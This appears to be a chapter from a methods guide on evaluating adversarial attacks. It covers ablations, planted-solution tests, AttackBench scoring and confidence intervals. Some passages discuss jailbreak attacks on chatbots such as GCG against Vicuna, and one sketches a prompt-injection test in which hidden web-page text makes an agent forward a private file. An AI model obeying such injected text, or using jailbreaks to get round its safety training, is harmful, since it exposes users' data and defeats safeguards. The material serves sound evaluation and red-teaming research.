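In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that labels network connections as benign or malicious. They looked for a single set of changes that would make the neural network label any malicious connection as benign.

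The attack builds up these changes through repeated updates, and three parts produce each update. A starting attack generates candidates, a selection step picks the one furthest beyond the network's decision boundary, and an optimisation step tries to increase that distance. Zhang and colleagues made four variants by replacing the starting attack or switching off the other parts.

| Starting attack | Candidates | Selection | Optimisation |
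|---|---:|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 | No | No |
| One gradient step | 10 | Yes | No |
| PGD, many gradient steps | 1 | No | No |
| PGD, many gradient steps | 10 | Yes | No |
| PGD, many gradient steps (full attack) | 10 | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues report the results as curves averaged over 150 runs. At small perturbation budets, all five versions performed about equally well. At larger budgets the full attack outperformed the others, and they conclude that optimisation played a critical role. Selection helped when the starting attack was the one-step method but made little difference when it was PGD.

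The curves support the claim that optimisation improves an attack that already has PGD and selection. They can't show whether optimisation needs PGD or selection to help, because no version has optimisation without selection or with the one-step start. The most useful version to add would have PGD, a single candidate and optimisation. Since selection added so little to PGD, this version might do as well as the full attack with roughly a tenth of the computation.

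The five versions also used very different amounts of computation. Zhang and colleagues gave them identical iteration settings, but the simplest version takes one gradient step to produce an update. The full attack runs PGD ten times, at about 50 steps each, and then takes up to 50 more steps from each result to find the decision boundary. With the same computing time, the simpler versions might have closed some of the gap.

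Zhang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on one setting, the step size. They tried several step sizes for their own attack and two others, and the best choice differed between attacks. Their attack still outperformed the other two when each ran at its best step size, which makes the comparison more convincing. They didn't retune the step size for the ablation variants, although removing the optimisation step could easily change which one works best.

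### Why a part works

An ablation measures what a part contributes within one design, against the targets tested. In the first routing example, picking words by their effect on the scores adds 21 points when the rest of the generator stays the same. That number could change if the researcher attacked a different classifier or used a better list of replacement words.

An ablation doesn't show why a part of the attack helps. Liang and colleagues argue that their attack benefits from considering words in groups, because earlier methods that score each word separately miss combinations. Their ablation shows that a chosen pivot set beats a random one. But a variant that scored the words separately and took the best few might have done just as well, so testing their explanation requires a comparison with that variant.

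Moraffah and Liu suggest that variety matters more in targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer, because it spreads the generated images across as many boundaries as possible. Their results allow four comparisons between targeted and untargeted attacks, across two sets of images and two levels of access. Variety helped both attacks every time. It helped the targeted attack more in two comparisons (8.8 points against 5.9, and 13.4 against 5.7) but less in the other two (5.4 against 6.6, and 4.4 against 6.7), so the ablation gives their explanation little support.

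To test an explanation, researchers need an experiment in which it predicts something that other explanations don't. Gleave and colleagues ran such an experiment by hiding the adversary from the runner.

### Relying on ablation instead of a rival

There is a reasonable case for using variants of the attack as a substitute for the missing baseline. They share the full attack's target, rules, code and judge, so the researcher avoids most of the mismatches that make results hard to compare across papers. She also knows her own attack well enough to tune every version properly, which may not be true of someone else's method. If the full generator beats all of its variants after equal tuning, readers know they can't get the same result by leaving something out.

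But every variant shares the same basic design, so the ablation can't reveal flaws common to all of them. If the list of replacement words lacks the ones that would misroute most documents, all four versions of the generator will miss those documents. Every part of an attack could be needed to raise its success rate from 1% to 4%, while a completely different approach succeeded on 60% of the same inputs.

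PivotAttack does have comparable attacks, so we can check how much its ablation reveals about its strength. Liang and colleagues compared it with seven other attacks on the same classifier, also with 100 queries. The variant with a random pivot set, which lacks the attack's central idea, still beat six of the seven on the Yelp reviews and four on the film reviews. Without those comparisons, a reader would know that choosing the pivot set added 3.1 points on Yelp, but not whether 16.8% was a good result.

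## Testing the attack where a solution is known to exist

The routing generator beats random search and all of its own variants, but it failed on 612 of the 900 eligible documents. The comparisons don't show how many of those 612 could have been misrouted, and nobody knows the number for the office's real classifier. However, the researcher can run the generator on other targets where she already knows a successful edit exists, and count how often it finds one.

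This follows the 2019 advice of Carlini and colleagues to try a new attack on models that are known to be insecure or were deliberately made so. They warn that it is easy to design an attack that will never work on any model.

### Targets already known to be weak

One kind of known-insecure model is a published defence that other researchers have since broken. If the best existing attacks have cut its accuracy to 5%, a strong new attack with the same access and budget should get close to 5%. The accuracy reported in the defence's own paper is the wrong target because later attacks have lowered it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claimed 99% accuracy until later work reduced it to 80%, and say that anyone citing it should use the 80% figure.

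Researchers can also weaken the target by removing the parts meant to provide security and attacking what remains. If a defence has a setting that is supposed to make attacks harder, they can turn it down and check that the attack starts to succeed.

A new kind of target rarely has defences already known to be broken, so the first attack on it can usually be tested only on the undefended version. Success there shows that the attack can work, but a mediocre attack may succeed too. A more informative test target would be hard to break but have a known solution for every input.

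### The binarization test

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to build such targets out of existing image classifiers. They call it the binarization test because it turns a classifier with many classes into one with only two. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the image. Most are inner points, which stay a little inside the perturbation budget. One or a few are boundary points, which use all of it.
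2. Run the copies through every layer of the original network except the last. These layers, the feature extractor, turn an image into a list of numbers that the last layer uses to pick a class. The test leaves them unchanged, so that the new model behaves as much like the old one as possible.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, drop the image from the test.
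4. Run the attack on the rebuilt model, starting from the original image. It succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that the model puts in the second class.
5. Try random images within the budget, roughly as many as the attack's queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

Each boundary point is a planted solution, an adversarial example known to exist because the test was built to contain one. Write $f^*$ for the feature extractor, $g$ for the new last layer and $x_b$ for a boundary point. The rebuilt model $h(x)=g(f^*(x))$ then satisfies

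$$h(x)=0,\qquad h(x_b)=1,\qquad D(x,x_b)=\epsilon.$$

When an attack fails on an ordinary target, the reason may be that no solution exists. Testing on targets with a known solution rules out that explanation, so a perfect attack would score 100% and any failure is due to the attack.

Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original's, because unusually large or small scores alone can stop a weak attack. The test doesn't depend on how an attack works, so it applies to attacks that follow gradients, see only labels or are prepared on a stand-in model. By contrast, many of the tests in the earlier section on bugs need gradients or a loss curve.

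### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They set the pass mark at 95%, and 11 of the 13 evaluations scored below it.

The lowest score Zimmermann and colleagues describe was 0.04, which means the original attack had found a solution for 4% of the images, though every image had one. When they read the code, they found that the model kept updating some of its internal statistics during the attack, which changed its behaviour as the search went on. They froze the statistics and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The repaired attack scored 1.0 on the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

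A second defence added a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Planting solutions that the detector accepts isn't enough to test such an attack, because the detector was tuned for the original classes and may rarely reject anything in the rebuilt model. In that case, an attack that ignores the detector would still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, where the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects. The original attack, which ignored the detector completely, scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

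Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed the classifier away from whatever answer it gave, when it should have pushed it away from the true answer. If the classifier was already wrong about an image, the attack could correct it. The rebuilt model is right about every original image by construction, so this mistake did not affect the test. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the test to a unit test in software, which checks one component by itself and can miss an error in how the rest of the program uses it.

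The other flawed evaluation passed because the test was too easy. Random images solved more than 75% of the test cases, even after Zimmermann and colleagues used ten times as many inner points as usual.

The test can also fail an attack that is good enough for its purpose. For four of the 13 defences, the improved attack that had broken the defence still scored below 95%. A valid success on the real target still counts, even if the attack scored low on the test. A low score means that a better attack probably exists, and that the attack's failures on the real target are weak evidence that the target is secure.

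### Setting the difficulty

Three settings control how hard the test is. More inner points make it harder, because the new layer learns to put more of the surrounding images in the first class. More boundary points make it easier, because there are more planted solutions. Moving the new layer's line between the classes closer to the planted image makes the test harder, because fewer other images count as solutions.

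Zimmermann and colleagues tried the third setting with three attacks on one defence. The attacks left the real model with robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the line moved closer to the planted image, the test scores for the two weaker attacks and for random images fell, while the strongest attack stayed at 100%. In this case, a harder test separated attacks that also differed in strength on the real model.

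A test can also become too hard. If finding the planted image is harder than breaking the real model, even a strong attack will fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and relaxing them until the attack's score is nearly perfect. To pass, the attack must reach a nearly perfect score at some setting, and that score must be well above the random score at the same setting.

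Someone presenting a new attack should be wary of this procedure, because it makes the test easier until her attack passes. The comparison with random images reduces this problem, but only if readers can see it. She could report the scores for her attack and for the random images at every setting she tried, which would show how quickly her attack's score falls as the test gets harder.

### A later case, and a bug that planting can't catch

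Another paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), also applied the test, to a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network, each working from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. The defence's original evaluation had used AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. On the rebuilt model, that evaluation found the planted solution only 60% of the time.

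Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack entirely from known techniques. A plain PGD attack with 500 steps left 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The largest improvement came from attacking a version of the model that averaged the predictions, then testing the resulting images on the real model. This cut accuracy to about 33%. Further changes reduced robust accuracy to 11%, compared with 62% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, it fell from 48% to 14%.

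An earlier version of their report contained wrong results because the attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output. The perturbations were up to ten times larger than allowed. One of the defence's creators found the bug. The binarization test would not catch this kind of error if it used the attack's own measurement of size, because exceeding the size limit only makes a planted solution easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues now have the attack save its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence and data. The routing researcher should save her edited documents in the same way and recount the changed words from the files.

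### Finding the answers by brute force

Text comes in discrete units, so researchers can sometimes find solutions by trying a great many possibilities, then check whether an attack finds them too. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* to explain why two leading text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, mostly failed on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language. The attacks could insert 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) into a conversation, but they made the chatbot produce the chosen toxic text at most 8% of the time. This low success rate could have meant either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

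The researchers built test cases with GPT-2, a small, older language model. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded the token that GPT-2 produced next. Some passages almost always led to the same token. For example, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", a closing bracket is more likely. In each test case, the attack had to find a sequence that produced a rare continuation like that bracket. The brute-force search had already shown that at least one such sequence existed.

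| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The attacks missed most of the solutions even with ten times as much text to work with, so their failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. Brute force scored 100% by construction, because it was used to find the test cases. The goals were outputs that occur about once in a million tries, so a fresh random search of a million sequences should solve only about 63% of them, by the formula for repeated attempts.

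The target strings were harmless, and GPT-2 has no safety training. Carlini and colleagues chose it because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, and argued that attacks which fail on an easy model are unlikely to work on a harder one. But an attack that solved every GPT-2 case might still fail on a chatbot.

They also attacked chatbots that accept images, where an ordinary gradient attack on the pixels produced the toxic text every time. Based on both results, they conjectured that better text attacks would work on text-only chatbots too. Zou and colleagues confirmed this within weeks when they published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the attack described earlier that searches for a string to append to a request. It got Vicuna to produce harmful text in most cases. The scores for ARCA and GBDA therefore reflected the weakness of the text attacks of early 2023,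 as the test had correctly indicated before a stronger attack was available.

### Proving the answer on a small model

Both methods so far create or select unusual cases. If the model is small enough, researchers can find the exact answer for ordinary inputs, including those with no solution.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification, which proves mathematically what a network can and can't do, to find the closest adversarial example to an image by a chosen measure of distance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how the method translates an image classifier and the image into a system of constraints. A solver called Reluplex then either finds an adversarial example within a given distance of the image or proves that there isn't one. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains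 that the search saves time by starting from an example found by an ordinary attack, then repeatedly narrows the range of distances in which the closest example must lie.

Carlini and colleagues used verification in 2017 to check a defence that retrains a model on adversarial examples, and proved that it increased the perturbation needed for an attack by a factor of 4.2. Such proofs can also help validate an attack. Suppose verification shows that 70 of 100 images have an adversarial example within the budget and the other 30 have none. An attack that succeeds on 63 of the 70 has a 90% success rate where success is possible, and its 37 failures consist of 7 images it missed and 30 that have no adversarial example. If it reports a success on one of the 30, either its perturbation violated the constraints or the scoring is wrong. This check would probably have exposed the bug that Zhang and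 colleagues had to correct.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes the method as slow and unsuited to large networks, although later work has made it more efficient. According to the 2019 guidance, verifying even modestly sized networks is often infeasible, and a proof covers only the inputs it was run on. An attack that finds 90% of the solutions on a small network may find far fewer on a large one.

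For the routing test, exhaustive search can also show that a solution exists when only one or two words may change. A 200-word document with 20 candidate replacements per word has 4,000 possible one-word edits and about eight million edits of at most two words. If the researcher has her own copy of the classifier, she can try every one-word edit for all 900 documents and every two-word edit for a few of them. Reviewers then have to check only the edits that change the department. If the generator misses documents that a one-word edit would misroute, she has found a problem without planting anything. But a good result with two words doesn't guarantee one with five, where the generator has to combine more changes and can try only a tiny share of the possibilities.

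### Scoring an attack against the best result so far

When no exact answer is available, the best known result can replace it. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, scores attacks on image classifiers this way. It covers more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations and gives every attack the same maximum number of queries.

The score, called optimality, starts from a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. A stronger attack makes the curve fall faster, so the area under it is smaller. AttackBench also draws a curve for all the attacks combined, using the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found for each image. Let $A_{\text{attack}}$ and $A_{\text{best}}$ be the areas under these two curves, up to the budget at which the combined attacks bring accuracy to zero. Let $A_0$ be the area if accuracy had stayed at its original level throughout.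 Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the score as

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{A_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{A_0-A_{\text{best}}}.$$

The numerator is the area that one attack removes, and the denominator is the area that all the attacks remove together. For instance, if $A_0$ is 900, one attack's area is 500 and the combined area is 400, then that attack removes 900 − 500 = 400 and all of them together remove 900 − 400 = 500, so its optimality is 400/500, or 80%. AttackBench averages these scores over nine networks to rank the attacks.

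AttackBench ranks implementations rather than attacks. The scores of 90.9% and 26% mentioned earlier belong to two implementations of the same attack, AutoPGD. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators*, these gaps often come from small details, such as the choice of loss function. Other implementations mishandled the numbering of the classes. AttackBench keeps the best perturbation an attack found at any point, so that successes are not discarded.

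The first attack of its kind normally has only one implementation. If that is the 26% version, the researcher has no 90.9% version to compare it with and may not notice the problem. The researcher could ask a colleague to reimplement the attack from the paper's description, then compare the two implementations on the same inputs. If the results differ, at least one implementation has a bug or the description leaves something out. This takes time, but it is one of the few checks that doesn't rely on the original code.

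### When every attack in the pool is your own

An optimality score compares an attack only with the others in its pool, so a weak pool can inflate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the routing researcher pools her generator with its three variants from the ablation study. Together, the four versions misroute 300 documents with valid edits, and the full generator misroutes 288 of them. In a simplified version of the score that uses only the five-word budget, her generator gets 288/300, or 96%. If someone then publishes a different attack that misroutes 600 documents, including those 300, the unchanged generator's score drops to 48%.

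The 96% is useful evidence that the variants add little to the full generator, but it doesn't show that the generator is close to the best possible attack, because the variants share its blind spots. She could also raise the score by removing any variant that found something the full generator missed.

Scionis and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they extended AttackBench from single attacks to combinations. Their method divides queries among a pool of attacks, adding them where they raise average optimality the most per query. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. They could compare the results with AutoAttack for three measures of perturbation size. With 12,000 queries, their combinations matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality in 35 of 39 comparisons.

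The fourth measure counts how many values in the image change, much as the routing researcher counts words, and AutoAttack has no version for it. The combination scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the 13 models, and Scionis and colleagues take this as a sign that it works reliably even where there is no established benchmark. But the pool for this measure contained only three basic attacks, each with restarts and with versions aimed at particular wrong classes, and the combination was made from the same three. The scores show that a well-chosen part of the pool does nearly as well as the whole pool with far fewer queries, but they can't show how good the pool is.

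Scionis and colleagues say that their scores are relative to the pool, and that the pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so it may give misleading results for defences that hide their gradients. The attacks in such a pool can all perform poorly, making the combined result poor too, and the optimality scores would still look excellent.

### The routing generator on planted cases

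The researcher now plants her own solutions by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the generator to write one five-word edit for each of 200 documents. Each edit must leave the document's meaning and correct department unchanged. The colleague picks replacements from the generator's word list for half of the documents and can use any suitable words for the rest.

For each document, the researcher keeps the part of the classifier that turns text into numbers and trains a new final layer. This layer sends the colleague's edit to the wrong department, and the original and a thousand other permitted edits to the correct one. She needs the classifier's parameters to train it, but the generator still receives only the scores, as it would in a real attack. Any valid edit that gets the document misrouted counts as a solution, even if it isn't the colleague's. The example and its results are invented.

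| Planted edit | Cases | Solved by the generator | Solved by random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Words from the generator's list | 100 | 90 | 17 |
| Any suitable words | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| All cases | 200 | 120 | 20 |

With the same number of queries, the generator solves 60% of the cases and random search solves 10%, so the cases are hard enough to need a proper search. But the generator would still fail the 95% pass mark that Zimmermann and colleagues used, so its 612 failures on the real classifier shouldn't reassure the office.

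The two halves of the table suggest that the generator's word list needs fixing, while its search seems sound. The generator finds most solutions that the list can express but does badly when the planted edit uses other words. It can then succeed only by finding a different edit that also works. The ablation study couldn't have revealed this problem because every variant used the same list. If the researcher had planted all the edits herself from that list, she would have reported a pass rate of around 90% and also missed the problem.

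### Why 32% can't be divided by 0.6

The generator misrouted 32% of the real documents. If it found 60% of the solutions that exist there, as it did in the test with known solutions, then $0.32/0.60$, or about 53%, of the documents are vulnerable. Let $v$ be the share of documents that can be misrouted and $d$ the share of those that the generator finds. Its success rate is $vd$, so dividing by $d$ gives $v$. This is the earlier correction for a judge's mistakes, applied to an attack that misses some solutions but never reports a false one.

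The 60% is the share of solutions found in 200 cases that the researcher and her colleague built, half with one kind of edit and half with another, and it isn't $d$. Using only the first half, the same calculation gives $0.32/0.90$, or 36%. Using only the second half, it gives $0.32/0.30$, or 107%, which is impossible. The results differ only because of the choice of planted cases, since the real classifier is the same in each calculation.

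Real documents also differ from planted ones in ways that could raise or lower $d$. Thousands of edits might misroute a vulnerable letter, which would make it easier to solve than a case built around one edit. Another letter's only solution may depend on an unusual combination that no colleague would think to plant. The new final layer may also guide the search better or worse than the original did.

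Dividing an attack's success rate by its pass rate can give an estimate that is far off, as it does for the evaluation that Zhang and colleagues re-examined. On CIFAR-10, the defended model classified 88.9% of images correctly with no attack and 61.8% under the original attack, so the attack fooled about 30% of the images that the model had been getting right. Dividing by the 60% pass rate gives about 51%. Stronger attacks fooled about 88%, which is itself only a lower bound on the share that can be fooled. For the defence where the original attack's pass rate was 4%, any success rate above 4% would have given an estimate over 100%.

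To estimate $d$ properly, the researcher would need a sample of real documents known to be vulnerable, chosen without using her generator or anything similar to it. Exhaustive search provides such a sample for one-word edits. For five-word edits, she can report that at least 32% of the documents are vulnerable and that the generator missed 40% of the planted solutions.

### Planting solutions in an unfamiliar target

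The binarization test needs a model whose last layer researchers can replace. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to some other designs, including one that classifies an image by its distance from a set of reference points, but they expect adapting it to be difficult or impossible for certain models. They encourage people with unusual systems to develop their own version.

Researchers should first run the planted solution through the whole system, under the same rules as the attack, and confirm that it works. Suppose the target is an agent that reads web pages for a user, and the attack hides text in a page to make the agent forward a private file. The researchers could weaken a copy of the agent by adding an instruction to obey any text on a page that is presented as coming from the site's administrator. They would then write a page by hand that uses such text to request the file,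 and check that the agent forwards it in most of several runs. After that, they can run the attack on the weakened agent without giving the attack any information about the added instruction.

The model's scores must also help a search move toward the solution. Suppose a routing classifier is planted with a solution that makes it fail only when a document contains five secret words, and it otherwise gives its usual scores. With about eight quadrillion possible edits to a 200-word document, no attack could be expected to find that solution, so a score of zero would provide no information about the generator. Keeping most of the original model, as the binarization test does, makes it more likely that the scores will change gradually near the solution. Random search checks for the opposite problem, a solution that is too easy to find.

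Researchers who can only query a closed target model can't replace any of its layers. They may still be able to weaken it with instructions, as with the agent, or look for rare outputs by brute force if queries are cheap. Otherwise they have to plant solutions in a similar open model, which may behave differently from the closed one.

A few cases with no solution are also worth including. In the routing test, the researcher could add a fake classifier that always returns the document's correct department, regardless of the text. The generator can't succeed against this classifier, so any success her code records must come from a fault in the code or the scoring. Some of the 288 successes on the real classifier may then have the same cause.

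## Sampling error, tuning and untried targets

Using valid edits, the routing generator got the classifier to misroute 288 of the 900 eligible documents, or 32%. Another 900 documents from the same office would have given a somewhat different count. A second run on the same documents might too, because the generator makes random choices when it restarts. The researcher has to account for this variation before she can say how well the generator works on new documents, whether it beats a variant by a few points, or whether it would work on another office's classifier.

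### What can change the rate

The most familiar source of variation is the choice of documents. If they are a random sample of the office's mail, a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ documents has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The range within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ is a 95% confidence interval, which means that ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. For 288 successes in 900 documents, the interval is about 29% to 35%.

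Tests of language models often use fewer inputs. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate. Commonly used sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and Beyer and colleagues cite papers that tested only 40 or 50.

If the attack makes random choices, its success also depends on the seed, the number that fixes those choices. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran four jailbreaks against five open-weight models with five seeds each. In most set-ups the success rate varied by at most 20 percentage points between seeds, but in one it varied by 50. They attribute this partly to using only ten prompts, so that one changed outcome moves the rate by ten points. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a network to write text to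 append to harmful requests, reports a standard deviation of only 1.1 points over five seeds on one model. But all five runs used the same trained network, so that figure doesn't include variation from retraining.

The target's answers may also vary randomly. In tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, changing the target's temperature moved success rates by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. When they sent harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting, the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

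Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model being measured. He suggests averaging several responses to each input instead. With $n$ inputs and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the success probability of an input and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome on it. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two responses per input cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of inputs.

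Judges add variation as well as the errors discussed earlier. Monteuuis and colleagues had a judge model assess each result ten times. For one attack, the share of prompts rated harmful all ten times fell from 86% to 32% when they raised the judge's temperature from 0 to 1. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also counted the variation from the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. In his applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding inputs makes the usual confidence intervals less trustworthy, because the intervals shrink while the variation due to the judge remains.

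Finally, the researcher chose one classifier to attack, and others may be easier or harder. Which of these sources matters depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to resample |
|---|---|
| A second run on the same documents would give a similar rate | Random seeds |
| The attack would do as well on other mail at this office | Documents |
| Training the attack again would give a similar result | Training runs |
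| The rate doesn't depend on who or what judged it | Judges and their instructions |
| The attack works on other offices' classifiers | Classifiers |

To resample documents, the researcher draws 900 at random from her 900, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. She does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as her interval. If she ran the generator several times on each document, she has to keep all of a document's runs together when she resamples, because five runs on each of 900 documents are still a sample of only 900 documents.

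Monteuuis and colleagues did not account for this in their own intervals, treating 1,000 prompts with five seeds each as 5,000 independent results. If the seeds always agreed, those intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be. Related inputs cause the same problem. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test more than tripled once he accounted for several questions sharing a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, not individual paraphrases. If the office's letters include many copies of a few standard forms, the researcher should resample the forms, not individual letters.

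One run per document is enough for a claim about new mail if the generator makes fresh random choices for each document, because the differences between documents then include that randomness. They don't include variation from anything that every document shares, such as a trained network or a single judge.

### Comparing two versions on the same documents

Suppose a variant of the generator without restarts, given the same number of queries, misroutes 261 of the 900 documents with valid edits, or 29%. (All the routing results in this section are invented.) If the researcher treats the two rates as independent, the standard error of the 3-point gap is

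$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32\times0.68}{900}+\frac{0.29\times0.71}{900}}\approx 0.022,$$

and the 95% interval runs from about −1.3 to 7.3 points. She couldn't rule out that restarts do nothing, or even that they do harm.

But both versions attacked the same documents, so she can compare them document by document.

| | Variant succeeds | Variant fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full attack succeeds | 243 | 45 |
| Full attack fails | 18 | 594 |

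Score each document 1 if only the full attack succeeded, −1 if only the variant did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is $(45-18)/900$, which is the same 3-point gap. With $b=45$ and $c=18$, its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{900}\sqrt{63-\frac{27^2}{900}}\approx 0.0088,$$

and the interval is now about 1.3 to 4.7 points. The gap hasn't changed, but most of the noise came from some documents being easier than others, and that affected both versions alike. With these proportions, an observed 3-point gap would need about 1,800 documents for the independent interval to exclude zero, and only about 300 for the paired one.

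Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever possible, and says they help whenever two systems tend to do well on the same inputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Pairing helps most when the two versions are very similar, as they usually are in an ablation.

Even a criticism of weak statistics can overlook pairing. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published claim that OpenAI's o1 model beat existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated from a chart that o1 handled 232 of 250 harmless requests correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. Their test gave a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that equally good models would show a gap this large about 12% of the time. But it treated the two sets of answers as independent. If 15 of the models'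 errors had been on the same requests, a paired test would have given about 0.02. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell from the chart which result is right. (Beyer and colleagues accept the original paper's overall findings, which also rested on larger internal tests.)

An ablation study with many variants needs a further correction. If there are no real differences in 20 independent comparisons, the chance that at least one reaches the usual 5% significance level is about 64%. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% for 20. The 45–18 split would still pass, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.1% of the time. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after such a correction. *Statistical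 Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a single statistical model that handles pairing, related questions and any number of systems.

The researcher can also test her analysis by comparing two runs of the unchanged generator with different seeds. Any difference between these runs is noise, so if such comparisons often produce intervals that exclude zero, she has underestimated the noise.

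### When an attack never succeeds

The usual formula is useless when there are no successes, because it gives a standard error of zero. Suppose the generator fails on all 300 documents sampled from another office. If its true success rate there is $p$, the chance of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%.$$

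This is the rule of three, by which the 95% upper bound is about $3/n$ after no successes in $n$ independent trials. The bound is one-sided; the exact two-sided 95% interval reaches about 1.2% in this case. An attacker who could try 1,000 documents might therefore still misroute about ten. After no successes on 50 prompts, the bound is about 6%, so a table entry of 0% could still mean a true success rate of several percent. The rule also applies to controls, including a random edit that never worked.

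### The best of twenty variants

Suppose the researcher tries 20 variants of her generator on 100 documents each, and every variant has a true success rate of 30%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so her best variant will show a rate of about 39% on average. On new documents, that variant would succeed about 30% of the time.

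This calculation assumes that the results are independent. If all 20 variants attack the same 100 documents, their success rates will tend to move together, and the bias will be smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants, the winner would score about 36%. Using 900 documents instead of 100 would lower the original 39% to about 33%. Picking the highest-scoring variant is still sensible, but its score is a poor estimate of how well it works. If she then compared that score with a single run of random search, up to nine points of the gap could come from the selection.

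The remedy is to use three separate sets of documents. On a design set, she can read every failure and invent new rules. On a tuning set, she compares variants and picks settings for the generator and its controls. She opens the final test set only when the code, settings and success criterion are fixed, and reports whatever rate she gets. If she looks at the final results and then improves the generator, that set becomes another tuning set. For instance, the planted cases suggested that her word list needs fixing, but she would need fresh documents to test an improved list, because she already knows how the old one did on these 900.

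The generator may still search for the best edit to each final document, since a real attacker would do the same, but the researcher must not use the final documents to choose the rules of the search. Copies of the same standard form should also stay in one set, or she will be testing the generator on documents nearly identical to ones used to develop it.

Beyer and colleagues propose that new sets of harmful requests include a small fixed subset for development, while the full set remains the standard for headline claims. They also propose releasing new held-out sets regularly, perhaps every quarter. They see a risk that readers will start to accept results on the development subset as sufficient.

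Small test sets make it possible for researchers with little computing power to evaluate expensive attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the string-appending jailbreak, runs the model 256,000 times per request with its default settings, so larger sets would shut these researchers out. A small set can also be enough when the effect is large. On 100 documents, the generator's 22-point lead over random search would have an interval of about 11 to 33 points, even without pairing. The 3-point gain from restarts would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

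### Settings around the attack

Some choices that aren't part of the attack still change its success rate, and adding more inputs doesn't average out their effect. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama 3.1 model with 100 requests, making reasonable changes to the template that formats the conversation, the filter for forbidden symbols and the model's numerical precision. Success ranged from 71% to 85%, and dropped to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. With 100 requests, the smaller gaps could be chance, but an error in handling one invisible space symbol on a Llama 2 model cut success from 91% to 63%.

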